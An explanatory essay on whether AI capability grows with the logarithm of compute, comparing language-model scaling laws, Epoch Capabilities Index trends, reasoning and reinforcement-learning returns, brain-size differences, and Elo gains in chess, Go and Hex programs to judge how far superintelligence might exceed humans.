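# Logarithmic returns to compute and brain size: how far could superintelligence exceed human intelligence?

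## What does it mean for intelligence to grow with the logarithm of resources?

Language models are programs that learn to predict the next piece of a text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. Since 2019 developers have improved them largely by using more computation in training. Each time developers multiply the computation by the same factor, test scores rise by roughly the same amount, a pattern called logarithmic growth. This pattern affects how far a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far better than the best people at nearly all mental work, could exceed human intelligence. If each step takes many times as much computation as the one before, the gap may turn out to be modest, although the history of the brain suggests that it may not.

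OpenAI released GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 between 2019 and 2023, and each was a clear advance on the one before. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that each advance took about 70 times more training compute. A human brain weighs about 1,400 grams and a chimpanzee's about 390 (Pittella, *The uniqueness of the human brain*, 2024), so ours is only about 3.6 times heavier. That difference, along with whatever else changed during evolution, separates an animal that fishes for termites with a stick from one that builds data centres, whereas a 70-fold increase in compute produced a better text generator.

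The best-known statement of the logarithmic pattern comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote in his February 2025 blog post "Three Observations" that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it" (Altman, 2025). By resources he meant chiefly training compute, data and inference compute, which is the computation a trained model uses to answer. He added that developers can apparently spend any amount of money and still get continuous and predictable gains. The slow growth did not trouble him, because he also holds that the economic value of intelligence rises far faster than intelligence itself.

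### Tenfolds and logarithms

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines training compute as all the arithmetic in the training run. The unit is the floating point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a 2 followed by 25 zeros. Because the totals are so large, people count them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

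An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a hundredfold increase is two orders of magnitude and a thousandfold increase is three. The logarithm of a factor, here always to base ten, is the number of orders of magnitude it contains. The logarithm of 100 is 2 and the logarithm of 1,000 is 3. Factors between powers of ten have fractional logarithms. Two triplings make a ninefold increase, which is almost tenfold, so a tripling is slightly less than half an order of magnitude, and the logarithm of 3 is 0.48. The logarithm of 70 is 1.85.

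A score grows logarithmically with a resource when

$$\text{score} = a + b \times \log_{10}(\text{resource}).$$

The number *a* only sets the starting point, and *b* is the gain per tenfold, the amount the score rises when the resource grows ten times. If a developer multiplies the resource by *k*, the score rises by *b* × log₁₀(*k*) however much the developer started with, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Going from 10 units of compute to 100 therefore brings the same gain as going from a million units to ten million, although the second step takes 100,000 times as much additional compute.

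Ord prefers to put the relationship the other way round, saying that each equal gain in score requires multiplying the resource again. His example is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Accuracy on a hard mathematics contest for high school students rises in a straight line as compute grows, but only because each equal step along the horizontal axis multiplies the compute, which can make the returns look healthier than they are. Ord observes that computer scientists usually take exponentially growing resource use as a sign that a method is close to brute force.

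Better software fits into the same formula. A training method that makes each FLOP do the work of three has the same effect as tripling the compute, so it raises the score by 0.48 × *b*. Researchers call compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms "effective compute". Ord, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, puts its growth at about twelvefold a year, fourfold from more computing and threefold from better algorithms. Since the logarithm of 12 is 1.08, under a logarithmic law this exponential growth raises the score linearly, by about *b* each year. Ord complains that better algorithms change *a* but not *b*, so a tenfold increase next year will raise the score no more than one this year.

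### Power laws and ceilings

The scaling laws that Altman appealed to are not logarithms. They are power laws, in which one quantity varies as another raised to a fixed exponent, and they describe a model's loss: its average error in predicting the next piece of text, where lower is better. The basic form in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) is

$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where *C* is compute, *L*∞ is a floor that the loss approaches but never crosses, *A* is a constant and α is a small positive exponent. Each tenfold of compute removes the same fraction of whatever loss remains above the floor. In the study that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, which fitted a power law without a floor, the exponent for compute was about 0.05. Ten times more compute therefore cut the loss by about 11 per cent, and halving it took a factor of about a million.

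To compare this with logarithmic growth, we can follow Ord and define accuracy as one divided by the loss. Accuracy then grows as compute to the power 0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 1.12, whereas a logarithmic law would add a fixed amount. Over a short range the two are nearly impossible to tell apart. If a power law and a logarithmic curve both start at 1 and reach 1.12 after a tenfold increase, they reach 1.26 and 1.24 after a hundredfold increase, and about 4 and 2.5 after a trillionfold increase. A straight line on a chart that spans two or three orders of magnitude is therefore weak evidence about which law holds, and weaker evidence about what happens ten orders of magnitude further on. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the power law as a local summary of experiments for a similar reason, since different experimental regimes have different slopes.

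The scaling laws describe loss precisely, whereas Altman's sentence is about intelligence. He gave no scale for measuring intelligence, so his "log" is best taken as a rule of thumb for how models' scores and people's impressions of them have changed.

Some curves approach a maximum score that they never pass, so the gain from each tenfold increase in resources shrinks as the score rises. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) fits such a curve to models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. The curve climbs steeply, then flattens near 95 per cent. In the flat part, a tenfold increase in compute adds only one or two percentage points, and the fitted exponent implies that each further tenfold increase should add between a quarter and a third as much as the last. But because nobody can score above 100 per cent on an exam, the curve would flatten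 however capable the models became. The flattening is therefore poor evidence for a limit on the models themselves.

A logarithmic curve has no ceiling, but the supply of compute needed to keep climbing it eventually runs out. At 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, a gain of 100 points takes ten orders of magnitude more compute, and a gain of 1,000 points takes a hundred, a factor larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord argued that gains that depend on exponentially growing inputs cannot go on forever. He allowed that a new way of using compute may take over whenever an old one runs out, so the long trend could consist of many stacked S-shaped curves.

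The phrase "diminishing returns" can therefore mislead. *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, a short note on the writer Gwern's website, points out that returns to scaling have always diminished. When people say that diminishing returns have arrived, they should mean that models now do worse than the known power laws predict.

### How large is a step?

Logarithmic growth describes the shape of a curve, but the size of the gains depends on *b*. If one score rises 10 points for every tenfold increase in a resource and another rises 120 points, both grow logarithmically. Tripling the resource adds about 5 points to the first (10 × 0.477) and about 57 to the second (120 × 0.477).

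| Increase in the resource | Gain at 10 points per tenfold | Gain at 120 points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5 | 57 |
| 10 times | 10 | 120 |
| 70 times | 18 | 221 |
| 10,000 times | 40 | 480 |

On the second scale, tripling resources produces a larger gain than multiplying them by 10,000 does on the first. Someone who knows only that "returns are logarithmic" can't tell which column applies.

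The size of *b* depends on the unit, so a large *b* does not by itself mean a large gain in intelligence. Multiplying every score by 100 makes *b* a hundred times larger without changing anything in the world. The base of the logarithm matters too, since 120 points per tenfold increase in resources is the same curve as about 36 points per doubling. A gain per tenfold increase is meaningful only when we can compare it with a difference we already understand, such as the one between a novice and an expert, or between a chimpanzee and a person.

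*What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expresses gains in capability partly as rank among human professionals. It speculates that each tenfold increase in effective compute could allow three times as many copies of a system, 1.25 times the speed, and a rank 20 times better. A system on a par with the 1,000th best software engineer would move up to about 50th. This makes the gain easy to picture, but two tenfold increases would improve the rank 400-fold, taking the same system to second or third place. Once a system passes the best human, rank can't measure how much further it has improved.

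### Two readings

Many people infer from logarithmic returns that further scaling will take machines only modestly beyond humans before progress becomes very slow. Compute grew 10,000-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4 by the figures in Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (5,000-fold by Ord's), and Epoch AI judged that another 10,000-fold increase was likely to be feasible by 2030 for a developer willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. If returns are logarithmic, that increase would bring about the same gain again. A further gain of that size would need 10,000 times more compute still, and no one could sustain such increases for long.

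Self-improvement might not lead to explosive growth in intelligence. A post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy uses chess as a model for machines that design better machines. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional only to its own logarithm, after a time *T* it has grown roughly as *T* × log(*T*), barely faster than a straight line. That would rule out the "intelligence explosion" that the statistician I. J. Good thought must follow once machines could improve themselves. The post's author acknowledges that nobody knows whether designing machines resembles chess in this respect, but finds it very plausible.

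On the rival reading, a small increase in brain size can produce a large gain in ability. According to *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* (Lancaster, 2024), the human cortex has the same layers as that of other great apes and roughly twice as many neurons, and researchers have yet to confirm any type of neuron unique to humans. The differences look mostly quantitative. Yet no other ape has recursive language or a space programme, and no number of chimpanzees working together could replace one competent engineer. If a small increase in brain size once produced so much, a further increase, this time in a machine, might do the same, and we would be badly placed to imagine the result.

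An argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn of the dangers of superintelligence, supports the same conclusion. In the version given in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), the distance from a mouse to a chimpanzee is immense, and the distance from an ordinary person to Einstein is trivial by comparison. An AI that took ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee might then get from ordinary person to Einstein in a day. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, found this very convincing when he first heard it. The argument works only if mice, chimpanzees and Einstein are all on a single scale and humans take up very little of it.

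Both camps can accept Altman's sentence, but they disagree about *b*, the intelligence gained from each tenfold increase in resources, measured in ape-to-human steps. The 3.6-fold increase in brain weight from ape to human is 0.56 of an order of magnitude, while the 70-fold increase in compute in a single GPT step is 1.85. If the same *b* governed brains and language models, and brain weight were the biological counterpart of compute, each GPT step would equal about three ape-to-human steps, and the two steps from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would equal more than six, which is very hard to believe. Either language models gain much less from each tenfold increase than brains did, or brain weight is a poor measure of whatever our ancestors acquired more of.

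## How much do language models gain from ten times more compute?

Loss is the most exact measure of how a language model improves with compute. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, averaged over a large body of text. A loss of 6 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 1 in 400, and a loss of 3 means about 1 in 20.

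### Two scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI measured how loss falls as developers add compute, training text or model size, which is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in a model. They trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and found that loss follows a power law in each resource only while the others are plentiful. The exponent of 0.05 for compute comes from this study.

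| Resource | Exponent | Fall in loss from a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 0.095 | 20% | about 1,500 times |
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% | about 9,000 times |
| Compute | 0.050 | 11% | about 1 million times |

The exponent for compute is the smallest because any increase in compute must be split between model size and training text. Training takes about six operations for each parameter on each token, so compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. With ten times the compute, a developer can train a model ten times larger or use ten times as much text, but not both. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of the increase for size, with a model about 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much text. As *Agentic Large Language Models* points out, this seems inconsistent with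 the exponents, since loss responds more to text than to size. Kaplan and colleagues reasoned that larger models learn more from each token and so need relatively little additional text.

Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) overturned that advice. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models and found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. Kaplan and colleagues had used one training schedule for every run, which distorted the losses of the shorter runs, and many of their models had fewer than 100 million parameters. Under equal scaling, compute grows as the square of model size, so ten times more compute allows a model 3.2 times larger, trained on 3.2 times more text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) traces the rule to a near coincidence in the data,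 where loss responds about equally to model size and to text. This keeps the best ratio close to 20 tokens per parameter at any compute budget.

To test the rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, an exam of multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0.

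Their fitted formula for the loss is

$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

The 1.69 is the irreducible loss, the error that even a perfect predictor would make because nobody can be certain how a sentence will continue. The other two terms shrink as the model grows and as it trains on more text. For Chinchilla they are 0.08 and 0.16, giving a total loss of 1.94. Extrapolating the formula well beyond the sizes that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to, ten times more compute lowers the loss to 1.86, a hundred times to 1.81 and a thousand times to 1.78. Each tenfold increase removes about 70 per cent as much loss as the one before, and infinite compute would remove only 13 per cent of Chinchilla's loss.

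Small differences in loss can go with large differences in ability. The same formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, only 0.06 above Chinchilla's, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. So although loss follows a very regular curve, we can't use the curve alone to predict how much ability a given reduction adds.

### The twentieth power

In his essay for Forethought, Ord first criticizes the axes of Kaplan and colleagues' charts. Both axes are logarithmic, and their ranges fit the data so closely that the line would run from corner to corner whatever its slope. Readers have to get the real slope from the numbers on the axes, where compute grows a millionfold while the loss falls from 6 to 3.

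By his definition, accuracy grows as compute to the power of one twentieth, so the compute needed grows as the 20th power of the accuracy wanted. Doubling accuracy therefore takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times more compute. The amount of text needed grows as about the 11th power of accuracy, and the number of parameters as about the 13th. Computer scientists normally count a problem as tractable if the resources it needs grow as some fixed power of the goal, but the powers they have in mind are rarely above 3.

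He makes the same point with the GPT series, in which training compute grew about 70-fold at each step, from 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2 to 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. He thinks people in any other field would expect a visible improvement from such a large increase in resources, and would take the need to keep multiplying them as a sign that the approach was failing.

The exponent of 20 is less reliable than it looks because it depends on measuring accuracy as one divided by the loss. When the loss halves from 6 to 3, that measure doubles, but the probability the model gives to the right token rises 20-fold. Neither number measures intelligence. No amount of compute could halve the loss again, to 1.5, if the irreducible loss is near 1.69.

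Ord thinks the Chinchilla results show even smaller returns to compute, since the loss on their chart bends away from a straight line and each improvement takes more compute than a power law would predict. But some of that bend comes from the floor, the lowest loss any model could reach. As *From Approximation to Emergence* explains, the straight line appears only after subtracting the floor. A model near the floor has little loss left to remove, so its curve must flatten even if training works as well as ever.

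Ord separates progress over time, which has been impressive, from progress per unit of resource, which has been poor, and he doesn't conclude that the laboratories were foolish to scale. Progress was fast despite the poor returns because companies could greatly increase their spending. When the scaling laws appeared, a big company could afford a training run thousands of times larger than any before it, and the result might be a system able to do more than half of all human work. Financial returns could also rise much faster than test scores, and models might become good enough to find better training methods before the money ran out.

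He adds that a person learns to think without reading the entire internet, so some far more efficient way of learning must exist. A developer who found it could apply it in data centres built for today's inefficient methods. If that happened, the gain we now measure from each tenfold increase in compute would be a poor guide to later progress.

### Points per tenfold

Loss is a poor way to compare rival models because they differ in their training text and in how they divide it into tokens. The best available substitute is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates by fitting an S-shaped curve to each of dozens of benchmarks and combining them into a single score per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. It uses no information about dates or compute, so any regular relationship between ECI and compute is an empirical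 finding. On this scale, GPT-5 scores 150 and the original GPT-4 scores 126.

Epoch AI reports that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, in a nearly straight line. In December 2025, its *Machine Learning Trends* estimated the rise at 15.5 points a year since the start of 2024, with a 90 per cent interval from 13 to 18.

To turn a yearly rate into a gain per tenfold we need the yearly growth in effective compute. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes effective compute as its main input because few other quantities predict AI progress as well. The calculation is a single division:

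$$\text{gain per tenfold} = \frac{\text{ECI points per year}}{\log_{10}(\text{yearly growth in effective compute})}.$$

With Ord's twelvefold growth this gives 14 ÷ 1.08, or about 13 points. The inputs are uncertain, and the answer moves a good deal with them:

| Assumption | Points per year | Yearly growth in the resource | Gain per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 4 times, algorithms 3 times | 14 | 12 times | 13 |
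| Compute 5 times, algorithms 3 times | 14 | 15 times | 12 |
| Compute 5 times, algorithms 44 times | 14 | 220 times | 6 |
| Models that do not reason at length | 6 | 15 times | 5 |
| Compute 5 times, algorithms ignored | 14 | 5 times | 20 |

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with an interval from four to six. The growth from better algorithms is much less certain. Ho and colleagues estimated it with the ECI method and got a faster rate than earlier work had found. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post, gives a rate as high as 60-fold a year, or 44-fold without some disputed data points. That rate measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls, and developers may find it easier to reproduce a level of ability than to reach it for the first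 time. If the 60-fold rate also applies at the frontier, effective compute has grown so fast that each tenfold increase has added only about six points.

A weakness of all these estimates is that they count every improvement between 2024 and 2026 as a return to effective compute, whether or not compute contributed to it.

A regression of ECI on training compute would avoid some of this, but it needs to know how much compute went into each model. A contributor to the discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* pointed out that such figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. Open models offer a rougher test. Meta and Alibaba release several sizes of the same model at about the same time, so the algorithms are largely the same across sizes. If each size saw about the same amount of text, compute is proportional to size, and the ECI scores give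 a gain per tenfold directly:

| Models compared | Size ratio | ECI scores | Gain per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 to 65 billion parameters (2023) | 9.3 | 96.0 to 109.7 | 14 |
| Llama 2, 7 to 70 billion (2023) | 10 | 98.4 to 113.6 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 to 32 billion (2024) | 10.7 | 107.2 to 119.2 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 to 70 billion (2024) | 8.8 | 115.4 to 125.5 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 to 405 billion (2024) | 5.8 | 125.5 to 129.0 | 5 |

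Most of these gains are between 11 and 15 points, close to the figure from the yearly trend. The comparison probably understates the gain somewhat, because it increases model size but not training text, and under the Chinchilla rule the best use of ten times more compute is to increase both. The last row covers the largest and most capable models in the table and shows the smallest gain, although Epoch AI's intervals for the two scores overlap, so the true gain may be several points larger or close to zero.

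At 10 to 15 points per tenfold increase in effective compute, two such increases would add 20 to 30 points, about the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### Large runs that disappointed and small ones that did not

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is the usual example of a large training run that brought little improvement. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) assumes that growth in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had stalled by then. In the discussion under the essay, Ord explained that he considered GPT-4.5 a disappointment because OpenAI was unhappy with it, according to leaks, and because the company barely announced it and soon withdrew it. He added that GPT-4 was so impressive at its launch that researchers needed new benchmarks to measure it, while GPT-4.5 had no similar effect.

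Several people in that discussion disagreed. One pointed out that GPT-4.5 had about 15 times the compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier GPT step had increased compute a hundredfold. On a logarithmic scale, 15 times is 1.2 factors of ten and a hundred times is 2, so we should expect a little over half the usual improvement. Another quoted Vladimir Nesov, who argued that people had been comparing GPT-4.5 with models available in early 2025, some of which he thought had been trained with about four times GPT-4's compute. That would make the real step closer to threefold, which at 10 to 13 points per tenfold increase would add only five or six points.

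The ECI scores support the defenders in part. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 and GPT-4 scored 126.2, a gain of 11.4 points, or about 10 points per tenfold increase in raw compute. But algorithms also improved in the two years between the models. If those improvements were equivalent to another ninefold increase in compute, the gain drops to about five points per tenfold increase in effective compute, well under the 13 that the overall trend implies.

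Ord also pointed out that the scaling laws describe loss, which could have kept falling as predicted while the model stopped becoming more useful. He imagined training a model on Wikipedia and then on an endless supply of nursery rhymes. Its prediction error would keep dropping, but it would learn nothing more about the world. If GPT-4 had already been trained on most of the books worth reading, more text from internet forums might have a similar effect.

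GPT-5 came out less than six months after GPT-4.5, probably with less training compute, and scored 12.4 points higher, so pre-training compute can't explain the rise. xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run for which Epoch AI lists a figure, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 25 times as much as GPT-4, and scored 146.9. It gained about 15 points per tenfold increase in raw compute, 1.5 times the rate for GPT-4.5. But xAI used roughly half of that compute for reinforcement learning rather than pre-training on text.

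The difference appears throughout Epoch AI's data. Models that don't reason at length before answering improved by 6 points a year, compared with 14 for the frontier as a whole. This may exaggerate the slowdown, because the slower series ends with GPT-4.5, and developers had moved their effort elsewhere by then. Even so, a large part of the recent gain must have come from two newer ways of using compute that arrived with reasoning models.

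### Thinking for longer

OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI published two charts of its accuracy on AIME, the high school mathematics contest, one against training compute and the other against inference compute, which is the compute spent on answering. The compute axes are logarithmic and have no numbers, but Ord worked out from the spacing that each covers about a hundredfold range. On the inference chart, accuracy rises from about 20 per cent to about 80, or about 30 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

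If we redraw that line with compute on an ordinary axis, it becomes a curve that flattens as compute increases. The first 30 points of accuracy gained use about 9 per cent of the additional compute, and the next 30 use the rest. If an answer costs one dollar at 20 per cent accuracy, it costs ten dollars at 50 per cent and a hundred at 80.

Ord found nearly the same slope for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another version of AIME, and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles. On some tests models do worse, and their scores level off before 80 per cent. Since scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, he supposes that the straight part is the middle of an S-shaped curve.

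A developer pays for training compute once and then sells the resulting model to everybody, but it must pay for the compute used in longer thinking on every question. Ord gives the example of an early reasoning model that used about 30 times as much inference compute as the model it was built on. Most of its improvement came from that longer thinking.

The gain can still be large for the money spent on training. OpenAI's GPT-4o (November 2024) scores 129.4 on the ECI, and o1, released a month later, scores 142.7. Ord estimates that the reinforcement learning behind o1 added about 1 per cent to the cost of training, so OpenAI gained 13 points, more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, with almost no extra training compute. If the whole gain came from thinking 30 times longer, it would amount to about 9 ECI points per tenfold increase in inference compute. This is an upper estimate, because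 the training also helped.

### Reinforcement learning

Models learn to use that thinking time well during reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer to a problem, a program checks whether the answer is right, and training makes the steps that led to right answers more likely. Pre-training corrects the model at every token, but in reinforcement learning the model may write thousands of tokens before it gets any feedback. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning supplies less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pre-training.

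He measured the return from OpenAI's own charts. On the o1 chart, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised accuracy from about 33 to 66 per cent, half as steep a rise as on the chart for thinking time. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 per cent takes a 10,000-fold increase. A later chart, from OpenAI's launch of o3, covers four orders of magnitude, three with o1 and one more with o3. Accuracy rises from about 26 to 88 per cent, or about 15 points per tenfold increase, in line with the first estimate.

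To compare this with pre-training, he had to combine several rough conversions. Andy Jones (2021), who studied programs that play a board game, and Epoch AI both concluded that a model needs about 1,000 times more inference compute to match the gain from 100 times more training compute. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, matching one GPT step would take about a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

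On these exchange rates, a tenfold increase in pre-training gives the same gain as about a 30-fold increase in thinking time or a 1,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. The ECI scores fit this surprisingly well, given how rough the inputs are. If ten times more thinking time adds about 9 points, Ord's rates predict 4.5 points for ten times more reinforcement learning and 13.5 for ten times more pre-training. Ord thinks that o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and that GPT-5 had ten times as much again. ECI rose by 4.4 points in the first step and 2.9 in the second. This agreement is limited evidence for the rates, because the models differed in other ways too.

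Ord argues that reinforcement learning drove so much progress despite its inefficiency because it started from almost nothing. Going from o1 to o3 took ten times as much reinforcement learning but raised the total cost of training only from about 1.01 times the cost of pre-training to 1.1 times. By July 2025, according to its own chart, xAI had used as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training for Grok 4. Another tenfold increase from there multiplies the total cost by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly ten. Ord estimated in October 2025 that the industry had already had a millionfold increase for no more than twice the total training cost, and that the next millionfold would cost a million times as much. He expected perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5 from cheap reinforcement learning. After that, he thought, developers might no longer be able to turn more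 compute into more intelligence, though they could still use it to have models spend more time on each problem.

One of his critics argued that models may not always need to think for so long, because developers can train the next model on the correct answers that long thinking produces, so that it reaches them with less effort. The same critic pointed out that comparisons between released models mix up changes in the underlying model, in the later training and in how testers ran them, so nobody outside the companies can say for certain how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. Another critic thought that developers had strong reasons to find more efficient methods and would probably succeed. Yarrow Bouchard replied that this had been equally true for years, and that the possibility of a breakthrough at any time is no reason to expect one soon.

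Scores from 2026 are a partial test of whether the end of cheap reinforcement learning would slow progress, and they show no slowdown by that summer. GPT-5 scored 150.0 points in August 2025. Epoch AI gives 155.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December, 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 and 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June. That is a gain of 12.5 points in ten months, or 15 a year, no slower than before.

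This counts against the idea that progress was about to stall, but it is only weak evidence about Ord's exchange rates, because he had allowed for one more jump from little extra compute and for ever longer thinking. Developers also keep their training curves confidential, so we can't tell how much compute of each kind went into the 2026 models. The gain from each tenfold increase in compute could have fallen while spending rose fast enough to hide it.

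The scores of small models suggest that the critic who expected costs to fall was partly right. OpenAI's o3, which led the index in April 2025, scored 147.1. Eleven months later, GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of its family and OpenAI's cheapest model, scored 146.3. OpenAI may have achieved this by training Nano on the answers of larger models or by finding better algorithms.

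## What do chess and Go programs show about gains beyond human level?

Board games show how quickly machines improve and how far above people they can get, while language model scores show only the speed of improvement. Chess programs caught up with the world champion in the 1990s and have kept improving since, and researchers have measured how much strength they gain from each increase in compute.

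### The Elo rating

The Elo rating, named after its inventor Arpad Elo, gives every player a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts how the players will score against each other. The expected score of player A against player B is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_B - r_A)/400}},$$

where *r* is a player's rating, a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players expect 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64, and 200 points gives 0.76. With a 400-point lead the exponent is −1, so the expected score is 1 ÷ 1.1, or 0.91. Only differences matter, and adding 500 points to everybody's rating would change no prediction.

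A player's Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of their strength. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, use a measure of strength in which a player's expected score is their own strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare this to a lottery in which players hold tickets in proportion to their strength and a single draw picks the winner. A 400-point lead means holding ten times as many tickets as the opponent.

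If each tenfold increase in compute adds 242 points to a program's rating, the rating grows logarithmically with compute, but the program's odds of beating a given opponent multiply by about four each time. Fogelson and colleagues point out that these odds may have no upper limit, depending on the game, whereas a win rate cannot exceed 100 per cent.

### What a tenfold increase adds

A chess program looks ahead by trying its own moves and the opponent's replies, and each move by one side is called a ply. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) describes an early experiment in which searching one ply deeper added about 200 rating points on average. Each additional ply multiplies the number of positions to examine, so the computation required grows exponentially with depth. When IBM's engineers planned Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov,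 they expected about 200 points from each tenfold increase in speed.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, checked this using 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019, a period in which the programs' computing power grew about a hundred-millionfold. They fitted a straight line to rating against the logarithm of computing power. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more rating points, or 73 per doubling, and computing power accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in ratings. For 104 Go programs since 1990, the gain per tenfold increase was almost the same, at 246 points, but computing power accounted for only 49 per cent of the variation.

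Go programs needed far more compute than chess programs to reach champion level. Thompson and colleagues roughly estimate that AlphaGo used 7,500 times as much computing power to beat the Go champion Lee Sedol as Deep Blue used against Kasparov. In the logarithmic formula, the two games have nearly the same *b* but very different *a*.

These slopes probably overstate what compute alone contributed, because programmers were also improving the software over the same decades. Thompson and colleagues cite a study that found a modern chess program running on a single 1994 personal computer would have played at Kasparov's level. Deep Blue needed 480 specialised processors to reach that level.

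Controlled experiments can hold the software fixed. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. He used the method of DeepMind's AlphaZero, in which a network starts with random play, plays against itself, uses search to find better moves than it would choose alone, and learns to choose those moves directly. He used boards from 3×3 to 9×9 cells and ran about 700 million games between saved versions of the networks.

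On every board size, the rating rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, until the program played perfectly. When Jones instead rated every version against one top program, the slope was 600. A player with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two-thirds of the time. Jones noticed that the same win rate arises in a simple contest where each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins. In that contest, ten times the compute is worth 400 points, and *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses that slope as a reference for the gain from making more independent attempts. Jones's networks gained somewhat more than this per tenfold increase in compute, and the historical chess and Go programs gained much less.

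Jones also found that ten times more training compute let him cut the search during play to about a fifteenth without losing strength. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in training compute is equivalent to about 225 times more search. In Ord's conversions for language models, it is equivalent to a thousand times more inference, so search substitutes for training more efficiently in Jones's results.

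Neumann and Gros repeated the experiment with Connect Four and Pentago, two games of making lines on a small board, and rated about 2,000 agents. Ratings rose by only 220 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, less than half the gain Jones found. Neumann and Gros could not explain the gap, but suggested that the games might differ or that Jones's networks might have done better because he increased their depth as well as their width.

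The trend does not hold in every game. Neumann and Gros (2024) found in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* that networks beyond a certain size played worse in checkers and the African game Oware. Games of both tend to reach the same small set of endings, which recur constantly in the training data. The larger networks learned these endings better than smaller networks did, but learned the more important early positions less well.

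### Shrinking gains at the top

The newest measurements show returns to search falling as chess programs get stronger. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained an AlphaZero-style program in two and a half days on eight consumer graphics cards, at a rental cost of $43. He then varied how many positions it searched before each move. Its rating was 1,658 with no search and 3,251 with 100,000 positions. Going from 100 to 1,000 positions added 469 points, the next tenfold increase added 189, and the last added 137. Each rating comes from only 100 games against one opponent, and the program ran its deepest searches in parallel, which probably weakened its play somewhat.

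*Useful data*, a collection of test results for Stockfish, the leading chess program, shows a similar pattern for thinking time. In older tests, eight times as much time added about 393 points at ten seconds per side for the whole game, and 218 at one minute.

| Source | Resource | Points per tenfold | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues | Computing power, chess | 242 | 73 |
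| Thompson and colleagues | Computing power, Go | 246 | 74 |
| Jones | Training compute, Hex | 500 | 151 |
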